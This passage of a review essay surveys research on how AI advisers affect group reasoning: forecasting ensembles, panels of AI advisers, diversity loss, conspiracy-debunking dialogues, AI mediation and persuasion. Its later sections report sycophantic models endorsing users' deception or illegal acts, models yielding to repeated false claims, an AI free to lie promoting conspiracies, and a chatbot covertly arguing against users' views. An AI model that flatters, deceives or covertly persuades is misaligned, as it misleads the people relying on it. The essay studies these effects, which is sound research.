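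Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models. He trained a statistical formula on past questions to weight each model's forecasts, then tested it on 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended. A model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine models got negative weights, meaning that the formula lowered its forecast when theirs rose. With only 15 models, though, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

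The formula's Brier score was 0.241, much better than the 0.313 for the plain average of the models but only slightly better than always saying 50%. Pooling can cancel errors, but it can't supply facts that no member has. Douven's models could not search for news, whereas Aitchison's received material that someone could have found before each event.

### Asking several AIs for advice

In these studies a formula did the pooling, but people who consult several AI systems have to pool the advice in their heads. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 participants in Japan descriptions of real people and asked them to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind. They first answered on their own, averaging 64% correct, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again.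 Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

Three advisers were better than one for income (74% accuracy against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but made no reliable difference for reoffending. Five advisers were never reliably better than one. With five, people improved when the advisers split four to one, but not when the advisers split three to two.

People relied on the advice more when the advisers agreed. On the income questions, people who disagreed with the majority of three advisers changed their answer 44% of the time if the advisers were split and 84% of the time if all three agreed. This hurt accuracy when the majority was wrong. People who had first answered correctly kept their answer 60% of the time if the advisers were split but only 21% of the time if all three agreed.

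Following a unanimous panel makes sense if the advisers are independent. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be right in 34% of cases and all be wrong in 3%, so when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they instead give the same answer in 77% of cases and judge independently in the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.77. They are then all right in 62% of cases and all wrong in 24%, so when they agree, they are right only 72% of the time, and a person learns little more from consulting all three than from consulting one.

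The AIs in the experiment were simple statistical models trained on the same data, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so their answers were probably far from independent. Participants had no way to find out how closely the answers were related. Treating three matching answers as independent would be another case of correlation neglect.

People can also give too much weight to disagreement among advisers. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often a panel looks divided, meaning that at least two advisers are on each side. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet the panel looks divided 61% of the time because a few of them are likely to make mistakes. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel will look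 divided more often than its majority is right. When each is right 70% of the time, this happens with 14 or more advisers.

Even a narrow majority can be worth following. If 14 such advisers split eight to six, the majority is right 84% of the time, because six votes on each side cancel and two remain. The majority would be less reliable if the advisers' errors were correlated. Sasahara and colleagues show in simulations that correlated advisers also disagree less often, so a panel can look more united as its advice becomes less reliable. They haven't tested how people react to such panels, but Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment included people who gained nothing from a three-to-two split, which fits the idea that a divided panel confuses its users.

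### Individuals gain while variety falls

Shared advice also changes how much people differ from one another. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people who made choices on 30 tasks, such as investing money, predicting stock prices and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to an AI before choosing. The AI flattered them and offered 63% more arguments for the side they already favoured than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom expected this to push people further apart.

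AI advice brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without it. It also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a right answer. This is probably because everyone received some of the same useful facts, and because people who expect flattery allow for it. When the researchers told the AI to flatter people even more, it brought their choices together less but still did not drive them apart.

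When a question has a right answer, this kind of convergence is probably good for a divided group. But people's choices converged just as much on tasks that depend on personal preferences, like how much to give to a stranger. Those tasks have no right answer, so it is harder to say whether the AI helped people by making their choices more alike.

Variety matters most when a group is looking for new ideas, because the group can use the best one and discard the rest. Suppose 100 people each propose a slogan, and judges rate the slogans 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10. The best will score about 75. If an AI raises the average to 55 but makes the slogans more alike, with a standard deviation of 7, the best will score only about 73, even though the average slogan has improved. If the standard deviation fell only to 9, the best would score about 78.

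In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI improves individual creative work across several fields but reduces collective diversity. They also find that it makes teams more productive and helps people work across disciplines, so a group can lose some variety and still benefit overall. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) tested the effect on short stories in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers could get ideas from an AI, but those stories resembled one another more. The least creative writers gained the most. Each writer has reason to accept the help whatever the others do, so the loss of variety is a prisoner's dilemma.

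One experiment with short stories may not tell us much about habits people build over years. Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert (2024) studied a longer period in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, following about 52,000 players on an online chess platform who could ask an AI to analyse their games. Players improved when they asked for feedback on games they had lost, but they mostly asked about games they had won, which did not help them. Stronger players used the feedback better, so it widened the skill gap. Riedl and Bogert used changes to the platform as natural experiments and found that access to the feedback also led players to specialize in the same parts of the game.

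Science depends on variety more than chess does, since a field can drop a correct theory too early, as medicine did with the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and its authors engaged less with one another's work. The scientists chose their own methods, and ambitious ones may adopt new tools sooner, which would exaggerate the gain in papers and citations. The narrowing may partly occur because AI methods work best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists away from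 questions with few data.

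## AI advisers meant to improve public reasoning

General-purpose assistants change how a society reasons as a side effect of doing other jobs. Some researchers want to build AI systems specifically to improve public reasoning. They call this work "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means the ways people find out what is true.

### What advocates propose

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, Lukas Finnveden argues that AI may come to do almost all economically useful work. This would change how researchers find new facts, how forecasters make predictions and how information spreads. Important decisions depend on all of these, so he wants people to start steering the change now. He suggests making AI systems' ability to find the truth improve faster than their other abilities,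 and helping the public trust the results neither too little nor too much.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make more specific proposals in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which concerns risks to humanity's survival. They want assistants that help leaders make sense of fast-moving events, and automated negotiators that help AI companies and nations work together. Their table of applications also lists forecasting systems with such good records that opposing parties accept the same forecast, and fact-checkers that can evaluate whether other AI systems are truthful.

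Newer proposals focus more on getting people to use the tools than on building them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that once AI does most research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly, and the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones. *AI for epistemics* suggests that most of the task may be motivating people to seek accurate beliefs at all. Downs's argument that voters gain almost nothing personally by learning the facts is a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

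The proposed tools are advisers that talk to one person, mediators that work with a group, and forecasters or fact-checkers that the whole public consults.

### Advisers for one person

The best known test is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's reasons with counterevidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the AI about something else. The dialogues cut belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

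In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to Costello and colleagues' paper. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and Meagan Phelan, the journal's communications director, said a coding error had also added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers posted corrected data that September. The new data cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in conspiracy belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The main finding looks solid despite the errors.

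In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, studied why the dialogues work by having 2,193 American believers go through different versions of the conversation.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First study, GPT-4** | |
| Nothing (the original dialogue) | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
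| The AI's replies are half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI and the person hold a debate | 11.9 |
| People know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI persuades without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second study, GPT-5.2** | |
| Nothing (the original dialogue) | 14.6 |
| One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| A conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. The first study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so a warning beforehand might still matter a little. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, though less than others. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most often shared the belief, the dialogue still lowered it by 7 points more than the control conversation. This is encouraging because, under Kahan's theory, beliefs that bind people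 to their friends should resist evidence. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports similar success with antisemitic theories, and the dialogues also made people view Jews more favourably.

None of these experiments measured a group's decisions, but a rough estimate suggests that the dialogues would help a divided group far more than a united one. In the second study, 23% of the people who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. Suppose each believer on a committee of five has that chance of switching, independently of the others. If three of the five believe a false theory, the dialogues have about a 55% chance of changing the majority's view. If all five believe it, the chance is about 8%.

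Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and was free to lie. The AI raised belief substantially when it argued for the theory and lowered it when it argued against, and neither the true nor the false side was consistently more persuasive. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

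### Mediators for groups

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator, built at Google DeepMind, that is designed to find a position people who disagree can share. The team called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It combines a language model that drafts group statements with another that predicts how each member would rank them.

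Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes a process in which each member of a group first writes a private opinion on a question such as immigration or universal childcare. The AI turns these opinions into several candidate statements, and the members rank them and criticize the top-ranked one in writing. The AI then writes revised versions, and the members rank these and choose one.

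The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards. The most successful statements followed the majority but also included the minority's criticisms, which suggests that the AI did more than repeat the most popular view.

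This is strong evidence about agreement but hardly evidence about accuracy, because the questions had no answer key. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer, notes that the researchers chose to measure consensus and fairness because they see common ground as a step towards collective action. If the speed-camera committee used such a mediator before its course on reasoning, all five members would mention the fall in crashes and the £200,000, and the AI could write a clear, fair statement in favour of renewal that everyone liked but that rested on two mistakes. A mediator that also pointed out regression to the mean would be a better adviser, though the members might like it less.

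Another objection is that deliberation gives people more than a statement. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Members of the experimental groups wrote to a machine, so they may have had less chance to learn to live with one another's views. Tessler and colleagues themselves observe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that researchers have done little to test AI systems for such tasks.

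### Shared forecasters and fact-checkers

An AI forecaster that everyone consults resembles the public report that improved the judgment of each of the five committee members but made the committee's decisions worse. It helps a well-informed crowd only if its own errors are small or if someone pools the crowd's estimates before people consult it.

An AI fact-checker's verdict can also depend on who is asking. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeated the same false statement to seven language models throughout a conversation. The most resistant model agreed with it in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%, and some models switched between agreeing and disagreeing. If each reply were independent, a user who repeated a false claim ten times would have a 73% chance of getting at least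 one "yes" from the least resistant model, and a less than 1% chance from the most resistant. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* adds that long conversations in which a chatbot stores details about its user can lead it to mirror that user's opinions. Two neighbours on opposite sides of an issue could therefore each believe that the same fact-checker had supported them.

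People also differ in how much they believe AI advice. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults checked claims about climate change with ChatGPT, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus found the claims and answers more credible. Credibility ratings may understate how much people learn, though. The heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's study criticized research that still changed their minds, and the conspiracy dialogues worked on people who distrusted AI.

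### Persuasion for any purpose

Advocates want AI to persuade people of true things, but the same skill can persuade them of false ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired AI systems and human persuaders with members of the public for typed conversations, often about 15 minutes long, on British political issues. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

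| Persuader | How far people moved towards the persuader's side, compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) | How much further the AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

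The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people's views shifted, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This complicates the encouraging result from *Just the Facts*. If facts change minds but listeners can't tell them from inventions, the accuracy of what they come to believe depends on whoever builds and instructs the AI.

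However, five to ten months later the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Persuasion also requires people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how often that happens. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then split them into three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

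The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero on that measure, though a finer scale showed a small shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The covert argument had few chances to persuade users because the chatbot raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. The relevant sentences came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

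The covert effect could still matter in an election because it could reach many voters. If 40% of voters used a slanted chatbot and it moved them by 1 point, the whole electorate would move by 0.4 points, as much as if 2% of voters sat through a persuasive conversation. Users would also all move in the same direction, so averaging across voters would not remove the error. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could catch a company doing this, because any slant has to appear in the chatbot's replies. An auditor could send it the same questions every week and compare the answers.

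### Assistants that agree with their users

An AI can also distort public reasoning by telling each person what they already think. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made them surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that changing the AI's tone made no difference when the content stayed the same (Fortune, 2026).

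In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them made their views less extreme and less certain. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it unbiased, but thought the challenging one highly biased. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, and validation made them enjoy the conversations.

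Extra confidence can hurt a group even if it doesn't change anyone's initial opinion. The three Democrats in the earlier example got closer to the truth because the least accurate of them revised the most. If flattery made all three equally stubborn, so that each moved only 10% of the way towards the others, their average would not change.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how an agreeable AI can mislead someone who reasons well. They used a version of a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and Ann guesses "even numbers that go up by two". An agreeable AI offers 6, 8, 10, then 20, 22, 24. Such sets are rare among all increasing ones, so if Ann thinks the AI picks its examples at random, she will take each one as evidence for her guess.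 If each is ten times as likely under her rule as under the true one, three of them take her from even odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of her false rule. In the experiment, with 557 participants, an ordinary chatbot held back discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People were five times as likely to find the rule when the examples were drawn without regard to their guess.

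Ann misjudges how the AI chooses its examples. If she knew that it only repeated her guess, she would learn nothing and stay at even odds. This may explain why ordinary flattering advice brought people's choices closer together in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. People who rarely used AI, and so had less idea how much flattery to expect, converged less.

The studies also made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary AI with no AI, whereas the largest effects in the other studies come from comparisons between a chatbot told to agree with users and one told to challenge them or stay neutral. By Conlon and Schwardmann's account, Rathje's team found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. So today's assistants probably don't push most users to extremes, but a more flattering one could. Market pressure to make assistants more flattering seems weak so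 far, since participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and among 102 other models, newer ones were no more flattering than older ones.

One conversation may also be too short to show the harm. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief, because the AI affirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the AI affirms that too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, that compared affirming AI with neutral or challenging AI. If talking to other people feels like more work, as the title says, groups may have fewer of the conversations that correct their members' mistakes.

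### Choosing a design

The evidence supports several design choices for an AI adviser, some of it much more directly than the rest.

An adviser should ask for the user's own judgment before offering advice. Once people have heard the AI's advice, nobody can recover what they would have thought without it, and a group needs those separate judgments. The conspiracy dialogues and the Habermas Machine both collected people's views first, but no one compared either with a version that skipped this step. Asking first can also show the AI which way the user leans, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. For a factual question, the software could record the judgment and hide it from the AI. That won't work for the conspiracy dialogues, which depend on answering each person's own reasons.

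The group should then pool those judgments separately from the AI's. In the earlier calculation with 100 people, this turned the loss from shared advice into a gain. A committee of five with the same individual errors has a typical error of 5.3 without AI, 4.6 if every member takes the same AI's advice before they average, and 4.0 if they average their own estimates before adding the AI's. Small groups therefore gain from shared advice in either order, but they gain more if they add it last. The best evidence is still the simulation by Berger and colleagues, since nobody seems to have randomly assigned working committees to one procedure or the other.

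Giving group members different AI advisers should help if the advisers make different mistakes, but leading models often make the same ones. The evidence doesn't come from human groups. Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, and Tsuchiya and Baba tested people who each decided alone. An organization that wants variety would have to measure how similar its advisers' errors are, because choosing different brands doesn't guarantee different errors.

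It also makes sense for AI advisers to show dissent and uncertainty, because Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave up correct answers much more readily when their advisers all agreed. Chatbots that challenge people's views make those views less extreme, but people dislike them and think they are biased. The flattery experiments suggest that an assistant could stay friendly as long as it includes the facts on the other side. One-sided facts caused the harm in Rathje's experiments, tone made no difference in Cheng's, and choices converged more in Conlon and Schwardmann's when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments. The Habermas Machine is the only tool here that researchers have tested with groups, and its best statements included the minority's criticisms. Researchers have not yet tested whether an adviser that admits uncertainty makes individuals or groups readier to say "I don't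 know".

Finally, developers should score advisers by their effect on the accuracy of a group's pooled answers. Scoring them by individual improvement or user satisfaction can favor the wrong one. For example, the overconfident assistant in the forecasting study by Schoenegger and colleagues made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate once the Bitcoin question was left out. A good test would randomly assign whole groups to different advisers, ask them questions whose answers will later be known, and compare the errors of their pooled answers. It would need many questions, because many people repeating an adviser's mistake on one question still gives only one data point about the adviser, and a single question can decide the result, as the Bitcoin question did in Schoenegger's study.
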